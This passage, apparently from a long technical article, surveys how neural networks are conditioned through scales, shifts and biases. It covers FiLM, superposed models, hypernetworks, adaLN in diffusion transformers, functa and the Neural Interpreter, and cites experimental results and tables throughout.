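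Yet bias training does work on images. Williams and colleagues trained a separate list of biases for each of seven tasks, all for one random network with 32,000 hidden units. Each task used small grayscale pictures in ten classes. The pictures showed clothes, ordinary digits, Japanese characters, or characters in the Ethiopic, Vai, Osmanya or Kannada script. On most tasks, accuracy was close to that of a network of the same size with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained. It was significantly worse only on the Japanese characters. The seven lists contain 224,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the parameters in one fully trained network.

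Some hidden units also varied strongly with the input in one task and hardly at all in the other tasks, while other units were active in many tasks. Units with higher biases tended to vary more, which fits the idea that low biases switch units off.

The frozen weights still matter when the width is limited. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues trained only the biases of recurrent networks so that the networks would generate a regular oscillation. This failed when the random recurrent weights were too small, whereas networks with trained weights were not sensitive to the weights' initial size.

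The simplest kind of conditioning joins a code to a layer's input, which changes only the layer's biases. The theorem implies that even this can in principle produce any continuous function from random weights, as long as the code can set every bias separately.

### Trained weights with random codes

*Superposition of many models into one*, by Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), instead uses random codes, which contain no information about the tasks, and stores all the models in a single weight matrix.

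Suppose there are K tasks, and W_1 to W_K are weight matrices of the same size, one for each task. Each task also gets a random vector c_k with one entry per input feature, and each entry is +1 or −1. The stored matrix is

W = W_1 diag(c_1) + … + W_K diag(c_K)

To use task k, the network multiplies the input by c_k before applying W. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, the signs on W_k cancel, and the result is

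W(c_k ⊗ x) = W_k x + Σ_{s≠k} W_s (c_s ⊗ c_k ⊗ x)

The first term is what the network for task k would have computed on its own. The sum is interference from the other K − 1 tasks. The product of two independent random sign vectors is another random sign vector, so the signs in the sum do not cancel, and each of the other matrices multiplies the input with its signs randomly flipped.

We can estimate the size of the interference from one output of the layer, which is the sum of N products, each a weight times an input feature. We assume that the row of W_k for this output is aligned with the input, so that all its products are positive, and that all products in all K matrices have about the same size a.

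- The signal is the sum of N positive terms, or Na.
- Each of the other tasks adds N terms of size a with random signs. Their average is zero and their variance is Na².
- The variances of K − 1 independent tasks add up to (K − 1)Na², so the typical size of the interference is a√((K − 1)N).

The ratio of interference to signal is √((K − 1)/N). With N = 1,024 features and K = 11 tasks, the signal is 1,024a and the interference is about 101a, or about 10% of the signal. If the layer also has 1,024 outputs, it stores eleven matrices of about a million weights each in a single matrix of the same size, and each additional task needs only 1,024 more signs.

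The estimate assumes that the row is aligned with the input. If 55% of the products are positive and 45% negative, the signal shrinks to about 102a, while the interference is still 101a. If the row is unrelated to the input, the signal is typically 32a, and the interference is three times as large. The interference matters less when the response is weak, because many features in a trained network need only be roughly right then, and it is still small compared with a strong response.

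The estimate also fails when a few products dominate. If 16 of the 1,024 features carry nearly all of the signal and the interference, N is effectively 16, and the ratio of interference to signal is √(10/16), or 79%. With enough tasks, the method fails even under ideal conditions, since at K = 1,025 the interference is as large as the signal.

Cheung and colleagues trained one shared network on the tasks in sequence, changing the sign vectors at each switch, rather than training separate matrices and adding them up afterwards. An ordinary network trained this way suffers from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks destroys what it learned on old ones. With random signs, the weight changes made for one task act like small random noise on the others.

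The main test used fifty versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. After training on all fifty, the network with random signs averaged 97.6% accuracy on the last ten, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary network. Two established methods for reducing forgetting scored 97.0% and 97.2%. The comparison with the ordinary network somewhat favors random signs, because the ordinary network received no signal identifying the task. The average over the last ten tasks also measures forgetting only over a short period.

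Accuracy on the first task is a harder test. In a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, accuracy on the first task was almost unchanged after training on the other 49 tasks. Smaller networks, down to 128 units per layer, did worse. This agrees with the estimate, which for 50 tasks puts interference at about 15% of an aligned signal with 2,048 units and 62% with 128. An 18-layer ResNet trained with the same method on CIFAR-10 also lost little accuracy on it after learning four more sets of ten classes with the same output layer.

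Cheung and colleagues leave open how many models fit in a network, but one experiment gives some evidence about the limit. They trained a network on pictures of clothes that rotated through a full circle over 1,000 training steps. Using ten sign vectors, each for 100 steps, worked well. Using a new vector at every step, which meant 1,000 models in one network, worked less well but still better than using no vectors. There was more interference, but each model also saw only a hundredth as much data, so the drop can't be attributed to lack of space alone.

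### What multiplication saves

A large enough ordinary network that receives the code as an extra input can approximate any continuous function of the input and the code. Multiplying by the code therefore can't expand what a network of unlimited size can approximate, but it can change what a network can compute exactly and how large the network must be.

Jayakumar and colleagues proved that replacing the linear layers in ReLU networks with multiplicative ones lets the networks compute some functions exactly that they otherwise could not, such as x². A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so it can only approximate a parabola, but a layer that multiplies its input x by a code equal to x gives x² exactly. They add that this is not of great significance in itself, because adding an exotic activation function would also provide new functions.

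The difference in size is more relevant. They trained networks on simple functions of two vectors and recorded how many parameters the networks needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.1. In ordinary networks with one hidden layer, this number seemed to grow exponentially with vector length for dot products and for gating, in which one vector controls how much of the other gets through. With a multiplicative layer, it grew quadratically. The ordinary network was better for adding the two vectors.

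These results are for the full bilinear layer, in which the code can change every weight. But feature-wise scaling is enough to compute the dot product. The network multiplies each input feature by the matching entry of the code, then adds up the results with weights of 1.

The exponential growth, however, reflects the difficulty of training, not a limit on what ordinary networks can represent. A product can be written as a difference of squares, ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, and a few ReLU units can approximate each square. A network built by hand this way needs a number of hidden units that grows only slightly faster than the length of the vectors, but training did not find such networks.

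Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, proved that two ways of approximating a function of an input x and some conditioning information need main networks of different sizes. In one, the main network receives x joined to an embedding, a vector that a second network computes from the conditioning information. In the other, a hypernetwork generates all the weights of the main network. They compared how the size of the main network must grow as the permitted error ε shrinks.

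With x of dimension m₁ and conditioning information of dimension m₂, the results for functions with bounded slopes are, up to constant factors:

| How the main network receives the information | Size of the main network | m₁ = 2, m₂ = 3, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork generates all weights | ε^(−m₁) is enough | 100 |
| Embedding of fixed length | at least ε^(−(m₁ + m₂)) | 100,000 |
| Embedding of any length | at least ε^(−min(m₁ + m₂, 2m₁)) | 10,000 |

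This is because a generated network has to represent only one function of x at a time, while a network with an embedding has to represent all of them with the same weights.

The table leaves out the size of the generator, which may be as large as necessary. To show that the total number of parameters is smaller too, Galanti and Wolf must also assume that the right weights are a linear function of a few smooth features of the conditioning information. The lower bounds also assume that the embedding network can't be arbitrarily steep.

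An embedding affects only the biases of the first layer. These bounds are still consistent with the theorem that biases are enough, because the theorem allows the layer to be as wide as necessary, and the bounds concern how wide it must be.

FiLM lies between the embedding method and the hypernetwork, since it changes more than the biases of one layer but far less than all the weights. Galanti and Wolf conclude that the main network can be small only if the generator produces all its weights, but their theorems compare just the two extremes and don't cover scales and shifts. In their main experiment, the target was the dot product of x with a vector computed from the conditioning information. The hypernetwork did better than the embedding method once its generator had at least three layers, and it kept improving as the generator got deeper, while the embedding method did not. But feature-wise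 scaling can compute that target exactly, so the experiment is evidence for multiplication in general, not for generating every weight.

### Capacity comes from the layers after the modulation

Scaling and shifting features is a simple operation, and a network can need surprisingly little of it. In the question-answering system of Perez and colleagues, the question normally sets the scales and shifts in all four blocks of the image network, and accuracy was 97.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five runs. When they trained a version with FiLM in only the first block, so that the question affected the image network through 256 numbers instead of 1,024, accuracy was 97.3%. With no FiLM, the network could not receive the question, and accuracy fell to 21.4%.

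Perez later wrote in *A Retrospective for "FiLM"* that the capacity seems to come from the deep network after the FiLM layer, which can turn a simple linear change into a complex nonlinear one. Without that network, the layer could only scale and shift features.

One way this could work is for the first FiLM layer to set some of its scales to zero, which makes those feature maps constant. The constants depend on the question, so these maps carry a description of it into the next layer, alongside other maps that still describe the image. The rest of the network is then an ordinary network with two inputs, which it can combine in any way its layers allow. A single FiLM layer can therefore do at least what an embedding does, if there are enough features to spare. The accuracy figures don't show whether the trained network works this way.

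The depth experiments give some support to Perez's explanation. A network with only one block, modulated by FiLM, reached 93.5%, about four points less than a network with one modulated block and three plain ones. Even the shorter network had a classifier with several layers after the block, so it did not test FiLM without further processing. These results all come from one set of artificial pictures and questions, and other tasks may need modulation at several depths.

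### What codes can express and what training finds

A theorem that the right code exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Galanti and Wolf make this point about their own result, though they take their experiments as a sign that training tends to find such solutions. Likewise, the accuracies in the random-weight experiments are only lower bounds on what the best scales and shifts could achieve. When Frankle and colleagues started all the scales and shifts at 1, the 866-layer network's accuracy rose from 82% to 84%, although it could express the same functions as before.

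Training can also find a different kind of solution from the one in a proof. Williams and colleagues compared trained biases with trained masks, which switch each hidden unit fully on or off, in networks with the same 10,000 random units. The masks kept about 4,500 units and reached 91.9% accuracy on handwritten digits. The biases reached 93.4%, with many more units active. Removing the roughly 3,800 units that varied least lowered accuracy by about one point. So the trained biases not only selected a subnetwork but also made small adjustments across thousands of units, which the proof does not need.

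Another example comes from Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. Their network computes

y = c_1 W_1 x + c_2 W_2 x

where the two numbers c_1 and c_2 are the code. The network is trained on two tasks that alternate in long blocks, and it never receives a label for the task. Gradient descent adjusts both the code and the weights. An obvious solution is to store one task in each matrix and let the code switch between them.

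Whether training finds this solution depends on how the code learns. When the code learned much faster than the weights, and a penalty kept its entries positive and limited their total size, each matrix came to specialize in one task. After several blocks, the network could adapt to a task switch by changing c_1 and c_2 while barely changing the weights. When the code learned at the same speed as the weights and without the penalty, training overwrote both matrices at every switch to fit the new task.

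The specialization reinforces itself. Once W_1 fits the first task slightly better than W_2 does, gradient descent raises c_1 during that task, and the penalty pushes c_2 down. The gradient for each matrix is proportional to its entry in the code, so W_2 now changes little and keeps its fit to the second task. Better-specialized matrices also produce larger gradients for the code, which makes the next switch faster. Sandbrink and colleagues also trained networks with three matrices on three tasks, then gave them new tasks that were sums of two old ones. The network with the fast, limited code learned the new tasks much faster than the other network, although both could express the same functions.

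High capacity can also lead to overfitting. Perez recalls that every early FiLM model easily fitted the training questions but did poorly on new ones. Fixing this took weeks of adding restrictions, mainly to the generator, where a linear map replaced a recurrent network for producing the scales and shifts. Another restriction was weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and a coauthor later found that removing it lowered accuracy by roughly 10 points.

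## What does modulation gain over simpler and heavier ways of conditioning?

Modulation doesn't expand what a large enough network can approximate, so the reasons for choosing it are practical. Its supporters say that it needs few extra parameters, that the computation it adds hardly grows with the size of the image, and that the code can act at every depth. They also say that many tasks can share the same features and that adding a new task takes few extra resources. The simpler alternative is to join the code to the input, and the heavier ones are attention layers and hypernetworks that generate every weight.

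### A record on CLEVR

The best-known early evidence comes from CLEVR, a dataset of about 700,000 questions on computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The questions involve several steps, such as finding one object and comparing another with it, and can run to more than 40 words. In 2017, Perez and colleagues' FiLM network answered 97.7% of the test questions correctly. People scored 92.6%, and the best earlier network that learned only from pictures, questions and answers scored 95.5%, about twice FiLM's error rate.

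The competing designs had more structure built in. Relation Networks, which held the previous record, compare every pair of locations in the image. Another design translated each question into a small program and assembled a network from modules to run it. It reached 96.9% accuracy, but it learned from 700,000 correct programs as well as the answers.

A much simpler network, which summarizes the picture and the question separately and joins the two summaries at the end, scored 52.3%. Perez and colleagues also trained a version of the modulated network with every scale fixed at 1, so that the question could only shift features, which is equivalent to joining the question to the input of each modulated layer. This version scored 95.9% on the validation questions, compared with 97.4% for the full version and 96.9% for a version with scales but no shifts. Scaling therefore adds about 1.5 points.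 Most of the remaining gap between the simpler network and the full version probably comes from letting the question influence the image network before it has reduced the picture to a summary, though the simpler network differs in other ways too.

Restricting the scales to between 0 and 1, as gating does, gave 95.9%, the same as having no scales. Allowing values from −1 to 1, or any positive value, gave 96.3%. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so the ranking of the restricted versions means little. But all of them did worse than unrestricted scales, which can amplify a feature strongly and reverse its sign.

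Perez recounts that the MAC network, whose architecture is built around reasoning in several steps, later overtook FiLM on CLEVR, especially with few training examples. FiLM's error on the full dataset was only 2.3%, which left little room for improvement, so the number of examples a network needs became a more useful comparison. FiLM needs more examples because it must learn from data what is built into MAC. Perez now thinks FiLM worked so well partly because CLEVR is large. In instruction following, other researchers also got good results with FiLM but better ones with an attention unit designed for the task.

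FiLM needed strong regularization on CLEVR, which makes later comparisons harder to trust. Many papers use FiLM as a quick baseline, and Perez sometimes wonders whether it would have done better in them with tuned weight decay or a simpler generator. TADAM, a method for learning from a handful of examples, addresses the problem more systematically. Its generator outputs deviations from a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, and training penalizes large deviations. This penalty made it possible to use a deep generator, which otherwise overfitted considerably.

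### New questions for a frozen image network

If the features of a trained network are general enough, a new task should need only new codes. Perez and colleagues tested this on CLEVR-Humans, a set of questions about CLEVR pictures written by people who were asked to make them hard for a smart robot. These questions contain new words and ideas, such as reflections and partly hidden objects, and only 18,000 are available for training.

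The CLEVR-trained system answered 56.6% of the test questions correctly. Perez and colleagues then retrained only the generator, with the image network frozen, and accuracy rose to 75.9%. The design that assembles modules improved from 54.0% to 66.6%, and a network that uses attention to select parts of the image improved from 50.4% to 57.6%. The frozen feature maps could evidently be used for concepts they had not been trained on, whereas a fixed set of modules is harder to adapt. The retrained system still struggled with hypothetical questions, such as which shape would be the most common if all the cubes were gone.

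Perez and colleagues froze the image network to avoid overfitting to so few questions. They did not report results for training it as well, so we don't know how freezing it affected accuracy.

Another test shows what a model can lose through retraining. It uses a version of CLEVR with two conditions. In condition A, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap colors. The table gives accuracy before and after further training on 30,000 examples from B.

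| Network | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 98.3% | 75.6% | 80.8% | 96.9% |
| Program and modules | 96.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| Attention | 80.3% | 68.7% | 75.7% | 75.8% |

FiLM reached the highest accuracy on B and matched the earlier record there with a third as much new data, but its accuracy on A fell by 17.5 points. Its accuracy on B had started far below its accuracy on A, which shows that it had partly memorized which colors go with which shapes.

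Modulation alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Even if training changes only the generator, an update for new questions can spoil the codes for old ones, because the same generator produces both. A table of codes avoids this when the shared weights are frozen, because adding a row doesn't change the others. The style-transfer network of Dumoulin and colleagues could therefore learn a new painting's style without losing the earlier ones.

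### Images stored as codes

Some networks represent an image as a function that takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so evaluating the network at every position produces the whole image. Instead of training a separate network for each image, designers can share one network and give each image its own code. The code is then the only source of information about which image to produce, so these networks are useful for comparing ways of feeding a code into a network.

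The usual measure of accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so a gain of 3 dB means half the error. Many of these networks replace the ReLU with a sine function, which reproduces fine detail better.

In *From data to functa*, Dupont, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave such a sine network a code of 256 numbers in two ways, by modulation and by joining the code to the input. They kept the code length and model size comparable and tuned the training of both. On small portraits that were not in the training set, modulation reached 25.6 dB. Joining the code to the input reached 23.0 dB, so its squared error was 1.8 times as large. Modulation with a code half as long still reached 23.5 dB.

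However, the modulation in this comparison only shifts features. When Dupont and colleagues also allowed scales, training left nearly all of them at 1, and scales without shifts were about 5 dB worse. So the 2.6 dB gain can't be credited to scaling. This modulation shifts every layer, while a code joined to the input shifts only the first, so the result is evidence for letting the code act at every layer.

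Mehta, Gharbi and colleagues (2021), in *Modulated Periodic Activations for Generalizable Local Functional Representations*, had reached nearly the opposite design. Their code passes through a second network, whose outputs multiply the features after each sine. They compared it with both simpler and heavier conditioning, using test images of 32 by 32 pixels:

| How the code enters | Activation | Parameters | Faces (CelebA) | Mixed photographs (CIFAR-10) |
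|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined to the input | Sine | 1.1 million | 20.15 dB | did not converge |
| Joined to the input | ReLU | 1.1 million | 28.31 dB | 23.65 dB |
| Hypernetwork generates all weights | Sine | 72 million | 26.70 dB | 18.07 dB |
| Scales at every layer | Sine | 1.3 million | 29.42 dB | 25.73 dB |

In the first row, the first layer computes sin(Wx + Uc + b), so the code c can only shift the phase of its waves. Scaling the waves, as modulation does, changes the input to the next sine and so alters the frequency and phase of its output. Mehta and colleagues give this as the reason for the failure. But with ReLUs, joining the code to the input came within 1.1 dB of modulation on faces and 2.1 dB on the mixed photographs. The failure comes from combining a joined code with sine activations, so it is weak evidence against joining in general.

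The hypernetwork had 55 times as many parameters as the modulation approach but did worse. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to its last layer, which has to output every weight of the other network and made training slow and unstable. A lack of expressive power can't be the reason, because the hypernetwork could in principle have generated the same weights that folding the scales into the network would give.

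One likely reason scales worked so well here and so badly in functa is that the two systems find their codes differently. Mehta and colleagues trained an encoder that computes the code from the image. Dupont and colleagues start each code at zero and improve it with three steps of gradient descent. They point out that the gradient for a scale is proportional to the size of the feature it multiplies, while the gradient for a shift is not, and suspect that shifts therefore learn faster. Under their procedure, the architecture of Mehta and colleagues was less accurate than shifts with a code of the same length.

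Codes of this kind also take little space to store. *COIN++* (Dupont, Loya and colleagues, 2022) used them for data compression. An earlier method trained a separate network for each image, which took nearly an hour, and stored its weights. With a shared network, fitting a code takes less than a second, and a layer of width k needs at most k stored numbers instead of k² weights. Cutting each number from 32 bits to 5 reduced quality only a little, whereas the separately trained networks got much worse below 16 bits. COIN++ still compressed images less well than the best methods. Its main advantage is that it also works for sound, medical scans and climate data. In COIN++ too, shifts alone did as well as shifts and scales together.

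### Many tasks in one network

When one network learns many tasks, they can help each other by sharing features or get in each other's way. Jayakumar and colleagues studied this first on a toy problem. Half the tasks were straight lines, y = ax + b, and half were waves, y = a sin(10x) + b, with a and b chosen at random for each task. They compared three small networks, trained on 20, 40 or 60 tasks at once:

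- one with the task label joined to its input,
- one with a separate output layer for each task,
- one that generated its output layer from a code for the task.

The network with the generated layer learned both kinds of function better than the other two, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks.

Generating a whole layer is generally heavier than FiLM, but this output layer turns 20 features into a single number, so its weight matrix is one row of 20 weights. Generating that row is the same as scaling each feature separately and adding up the results. The toy result therefore applies to feature-wise scaling too.

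Separate output layers also give every task its own weights, so their worse results are harder to explain. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that separate layers prevent transfer between tasks, and that each layer receives updates only from its own task. A generated layer gets its weights from a code through a map trained on all tasks. If their explanation is right, the advantage comes as much from sharing this map as from multiplication.

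They then used DMLab-30, a set of 30 video-game-like tasks in which an agent moves through 3D scenes to play laser tag, navigate or test its memory. All tasks shared the agent's convolutional and recurrent layers. Only the final layers, which choose actions and estimate future reward, varied. Separate final layers for each task worked better than shared ones, and layers generated from the task label worked better still. Surprisingly, the agent did as well or better when it generated these layers from its own recurrent state, without the label. Apparently the agent can infer which task it is in, and the generated layers help it use that information.

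The agent averaged 73% of the human score, with each task capped at 100%. This only matched PopArt, the best method at the time, which adjusts for the different sizes of reward in different tasks, but Jayakumar and colleagues' method was simpler and had no additional settings to tune. Their policy layer outputs a value for each of several actions, so its generated matrix is full. This makes the result weaker evidence for FiLM than the toy problem is.

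Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of multiplication from the effect of using the code at every depth. The task was to predict a curve from a few of its points, using a code that summarized those points. A network with one multiplicative layer at the end predicted better than networks with the code joined to the input or to every layer. In functa, by contrast, using the code at every depth was enough, and scales added nothing.

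### Tokens, attention or adaptive normalization

Diffusion transformers provide the most direct comparison with attention. Peebles and Xie trained their largest model with each of their four conditioning methods. They judged the images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

| Conditioning | Parameters | Operations per pass | FID after 400,000 training steps |
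|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra tokens | 449 million | 119.4 billion | 35.2 |
| Additional attention layer | 598 million | 137.6 billion | 26.1 |
| adaLN | 600 million | 118.6 billion | 25.2 |
| adaLN-Zero | 675 million | 118.6 billion | 19.5 |

Plain adaLN performed about as well as the additional attention layer, beating it by less than one point, and needed 14% fewer operations. Adding the gates that start at zero brought a larger gain of almost six points. Peebles and Xie didn't give the attention version the same start, so some of adaLN-Zero's lead over attention may come from how training begins, and a gated attention layer might close part of the gap.

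The version with extra tokens has a third fewer parameters than adaLN-Zero, but that is unlikely to explain its poor result. A smaller network with adaLN-Zero has 458 million parameters, nearly the same number, and needs only 80.7 billion operations. After the same number of training steps, its FID was 23.3, against 35.2 for the version with extra tokens.

The generator in adaLN-Zero takes about 0.2 billion operations per image, compared with 19 billion for the additional attention layer. Doubling the width and height of the image raises the network's total from 118.6 to 524.6 billion operations, but the generator still takes 0.2 billion. Applying the scales and shifts does take longer on a larger image, since every feature value needs a multiplication and an addition, but this is a tiny amount of computation next to the fixed layers. In the image network of Perez and colleagues, for example,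 a 3-by-3 convolution needs 1,152 multiplications for every value it outputs.

The claim that modulation saves parameters is weaker. A code needs only a few numbers per layer, but the generator that produces them can be large. In the largest diffusion transformer, it accounts for a third of all parameters. In the FiLM system, the linear map from the question code to the scales and shifts has 4.2 million weights, more than six times as many as the four convolutional blocks it modulates. Modulation adds few parameters when the codes are short or come from a small table, as in style transfer.

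### The same change at every location

FiLM treats all locations in an image alike, but this is less of a handicap on CLEVR than it sounds, because selecting features indirectly selects locations. If the question amplifies a feature that responds to red objects, the activations become large where there is something red and stay small elsewhere. Perez and colleagues suggest that this indirect selection is why FiLM beat the attention network on CLEVR by 21 points. They also trained a version that could not exchange information between locations until near the end of the network, and it reached 95.3%. However, that version started from a pretrained network's features, which already contain information about each location's surroundings.

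But FiLM can't treat two places differently if their features are the same. To help with spatial questions, the main CLEVR network also received two maps giving each location's horizontal and vertical position. The limitation matters more in a task Perez describes, in which a person corrects a computer's labeling of an image by saying, for instance, that there should be water in the middle. FiLM worked on this task, but adding modulation that varies across the image worked better.

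One solution is to give each part of the image its own code. Mehta and colleagues cut large photographs into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels and computed a code for each. Their network reproduced photographs it had not seen at 38.0 dB in about 15 seconds. Training a separate network on each whole photograph took about an hour and reached at most 28.5 dB. Most of this gain probably comes from the tiles, since a version of their model with ReLUs in place of sines still reached 34.7 dB. However, the number of codes grows with the image, which removes one of the original advantages of modulation. The network in *One-Way Coupling* has the same drawback because it uses a separate code for each patch of the background, but it computes these codes only once per simulation.

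Text prompts often describe particular parts of a picture, which is a reason to supply the full prompt through attention, as the text-to-image network of Zeng and colleagues does. Different patches can then use different words.

### Is the modulation path still needed?

AdaLN brought that same network little benefit, which is the clearest recent reason for doubt. This does not conflict with Peebles and Xie's result, because their network received the class only through the method they were testing.

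A 2026 study of simulated robots favored modulation. It examined the Decision Transformer, which learns to act from a fixed set of recordings. The model reads a sequence of past observations, past actions and "returns-to-go", the total reward still to be earned from each moment on. During use, a person sets a high target return, and the model predicts actions that fit it. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that only the latest return-to-go matters, because the difference between two successive ones is a reward the robot has already received. Under the field's standard assumptions, that reward adds no information beyond the observations and actions.

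They therefore removed all returns from the sequence, which made it a third shorter, and used adaLN to apply the latest return to the transformer's final output vector. They also tried a smaller change, which kept the returns as tokens but hid all except the latest from the attention layers. Each method controlled three simulated robots (hopper, walker and halfcheetah) after training on three sets of recordings for each robot. Scores are normalized.

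| How the return enters | Average of nine tests | Hopper, medium-quality recordings | Halfcheetah, medium-quality recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All returns as tokens | 75.0 | 68.3 | 42.5 |
| Only the latest return visible | 75.3 | 69.1 | 43.2 |
| Latest return through adaLN | 82.6 | 99.4 | 43.0 |

Hiding the old returns made almost no difference, so attention did not match adaLN even with the same information. But nearly half of the total improvement comes from a single test, the hopper with medium-quality recordings, and all three methods scored the same in the puzzle game 2048. The adaLN version also adds the return later, leaving it out of the transformer's input and using it only to modulate the final vector. Wang and colleagues did not test joining the return to that vector instead, so the improvement may come from adding the return late rather than from scaling.

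Their generator is a single linear layer that turns one number, the return, into 128 scales and 128 shifts. Adding a second layer and a ReLU lowered the hopper's score from 99.4 to 90.3. Perez also found that a simpler generator worked better, and a deeper one brought no benefit in the image model BigGAN.

Current image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, still use modulation, and researchers are extending it. The modulation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 depends only on the prompt and the time step, so it can't respond if the picture starts to go wrong. *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* adds a small transformer that also takes the half-finished picture as input and corrects the scales, shifts and gates during the first half of the denoising steps. All the original weights stay frozen, and training took fewer than 10,000 updates on one graphics card. Earlier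 work promised that modulation could add new tasks with little training, and this paper applies that idea to a large modern model. It reports consistent improvements in image quality, but one of its main measures, an automatic predictor of human preferences, is also one of the scores it used for training. Gains on that measure may partly reflect training to raise the score rather than better images.

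## In what sense is a code vector a program?

A code determines which function a fixed set of weights computes, much as a program determines what the fixed circuits of a computer compute. Gondal and colleagues described the modulated linear layer as a programmable module whose program is the code, and in 2021 they built a whole transformer, the Neural Interpreter, out of such layers.

Whether a code vector is a program depends on what we expect of a program. The interpreter for a language like Python runs programs that nobody had written when it was built. Programmers combine small parts into larger ones, use the same part in many places, and can read a program's text to find out what it does. There is good evidence that networks reuse codes, and some evidence that a trained network can run new ones. The evidence that codes can be combined is weak for single code vectors and strong only for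 a 2026 system that uses sequences of discrete tokens instead. The numbers in a code vector can't be understood on their own, because their meaning depends on the weights that process them.

### One interpreter, several functions

The Neural Interpreter takes a set of vectors as input. For an image, the set contains vectors that represent the patches and one learned vector per task, called the task token. The network passes the task token's final value to a classifier.

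1. It has a small number of functions. Each is a pair of vectors: a signature, which determines what inputs the function gets, and a code, which determines what happens to them.
2. A small type-inference network computes a type for each element of the set. Types and signatures are vectors of length 1 with the same number of entries.
3. The network compares each type t with each signature s by their cosine similarity, s·t. If the distance 1 − s·t is below a cutoff τ, the function gets access to the element with weight exp(−(1 − s·t)/σ), where σ is learned. Otherwise the weight is zero. For each element, the network divides the weights by their sum over all functions.
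4. A shared interpreter processes the elements once for each function, in parallel. It consists of ordinary transformer layers, except that every linear layer in them is a ModLin layer that receives the function's code. Gondal and colleagues call one such layer a line of code. The weights from step 3 also multiply the attention between elements, so a function can mix only elements it has access to.
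5. Each element adds up the results from its functions, weighted by how well they matched. An element that matches no function stays as it was.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one function iteration. The network repeats this iteration several times with the same weights. Each iteration changes the elements and therefore their types, so an element can go through one function, then another, then the first again. The repeated iterations form a script, and a network can stack several scripts, each with its own functions and weights.

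(In the printed equation for step 3, the inequality is reversed, so that only distant elements would get through. The explanation in words and the appendix both have it the way given here.)

Suppose an element's type has similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6 to three signatures, with σ = 0.5 and τ = 1.4. The distances are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.6, so the third function gets no access. The other two get weights of 0.82 and 0.30, which normalize to 73% and 27%. The element goes through both functions and the results are blended, whereas a line in a program would call one function.

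The cutoff is also loose. In one of the main networks, which uses τ = 1.4 and types of 24 numbers, about 98% of random directions would be close enough to any given signature to pass. Most of the routing must therefore come from the weights.

The other programming terms are also loose. A "line of code" is a layer that all the functions share, and the functions differ only in how their codes scale the layer's inputs.

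### Can the network rewire its functions?

To test whether the functions are reusable parts, Gondal and colleagues needed tasks that all have the same building blocks. They extended logic to numbers between 0 and 1:

and(a, b) = ab

not(a) = 1 − a

or(a, b) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

For 0 and 1, these give the usual results. A logical function of five inputs has a truth table with 32 rows, and Gondal and colleagues chose the outputs of 30 such tables by coin flips. They trained a network with four functions per script on 20 of the resulting tasks, then briefly trained it on the other ten while freezing different parts of it. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the network explains.

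| What they trained on the ten new tasks | R² |
|---|---|
| Task tokens only | 0.920 |
| Task tokens and routing (signatures and type inference) | 0.986 |
| Everything | 0.995 |

New routing reduces the unexplained variation from 8.0% to 1.4%, with the codes and the interpreter unchanged. Gondal and colleagues conclude that the network has learned primitives it can recombine.

This is reasonable, but the test doesn't separate the effect of changing the routing from the effect of training more weights. The ten task tokens contain 1,280 numbers, while the type-inference networks have tens of thousands of weights, and training more weights usually helps. Training an equal number of weights elsewhere in the network would have shown whether changing the routing helps more. The result for tokens alone also suggests that much of what the new tasks needed was already available without changing the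 routing.

### New codes for a trained interpreter

Calling the shared layers an interpreter would be better justified if they could run codes that were not used in training. Gondal and colleagues trained a Neural Interpreter with five functions on three datasets of digits: MNIST, a version with cluttered backgrounds, and photographed house numbers. It had about 640,000 parameters, yet its accuracy on each dataset was within 0.2 points of that of a vision transformer with 1.8 million. They then gave both networks K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The Neural Interpreter did clearly better with few examples, and the gap closed as the number of examples grew. But the two networks differ in size, routing and weight sharing, so the result doesn't show that the codes were responsible.

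Gondal and colleagues next isolated the functions better by freezing the interpreter and training only codes and signatures on 8,192 of the characters. Accuracy rose as they added functions beyond the original five. Each new function takes only 216 numbers, 192 for the code and 24 for the signature. So the frozen layers can compute something useful from codes they were never trained on, at least when the new task resembles the old ones. However, these codes came from gradient descent through the interpreter, and nobody wrote one to do a particular job.

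The old codes were useful too. The network ended up less accurate when Gondal and colleagues replaced them with random codes before adapting it to K-MNIST. This is the most direct evidence of reuse.

They also removed functions at random from the trained network, and accuracy on the digits fell gradually. They take this as a sign that the functions are autonomous. We'd also expect this if each function adds a share to a sum. The gradual fall makes the functions look less like parts of a program, which often stops working when one subroutine is missing.

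In a side experiment of 100 training runs with randomly chosen settings, Gondal and colleagues froze the codes at their random starting values in some runs and trained them in others. The networks with frozen codes were slightly less consistent but otherwise worked almost as well, because the interpreter can learn to respond usefully to whatever vectors it gets, as it did with the random sign vectors of Cheung and colleagues. Processor instructions are arbitrary numbers too, but their meanings are documented, whereas the meaning of a code vector is recorded only in the trained weights.

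### Familiar rules in new combinations

Raven's Progressive Matrices are an intelligence test in which a person completes a three-by-three grid of pictures. Gondal and colleagues used computer-generated versions with eight possible answers, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. Each puzzle follows one or more triples of a rule, an attribute and a kind of object, such as "the size of the shapes increases from panel to panel". Most of the test sets contain something missing from training.

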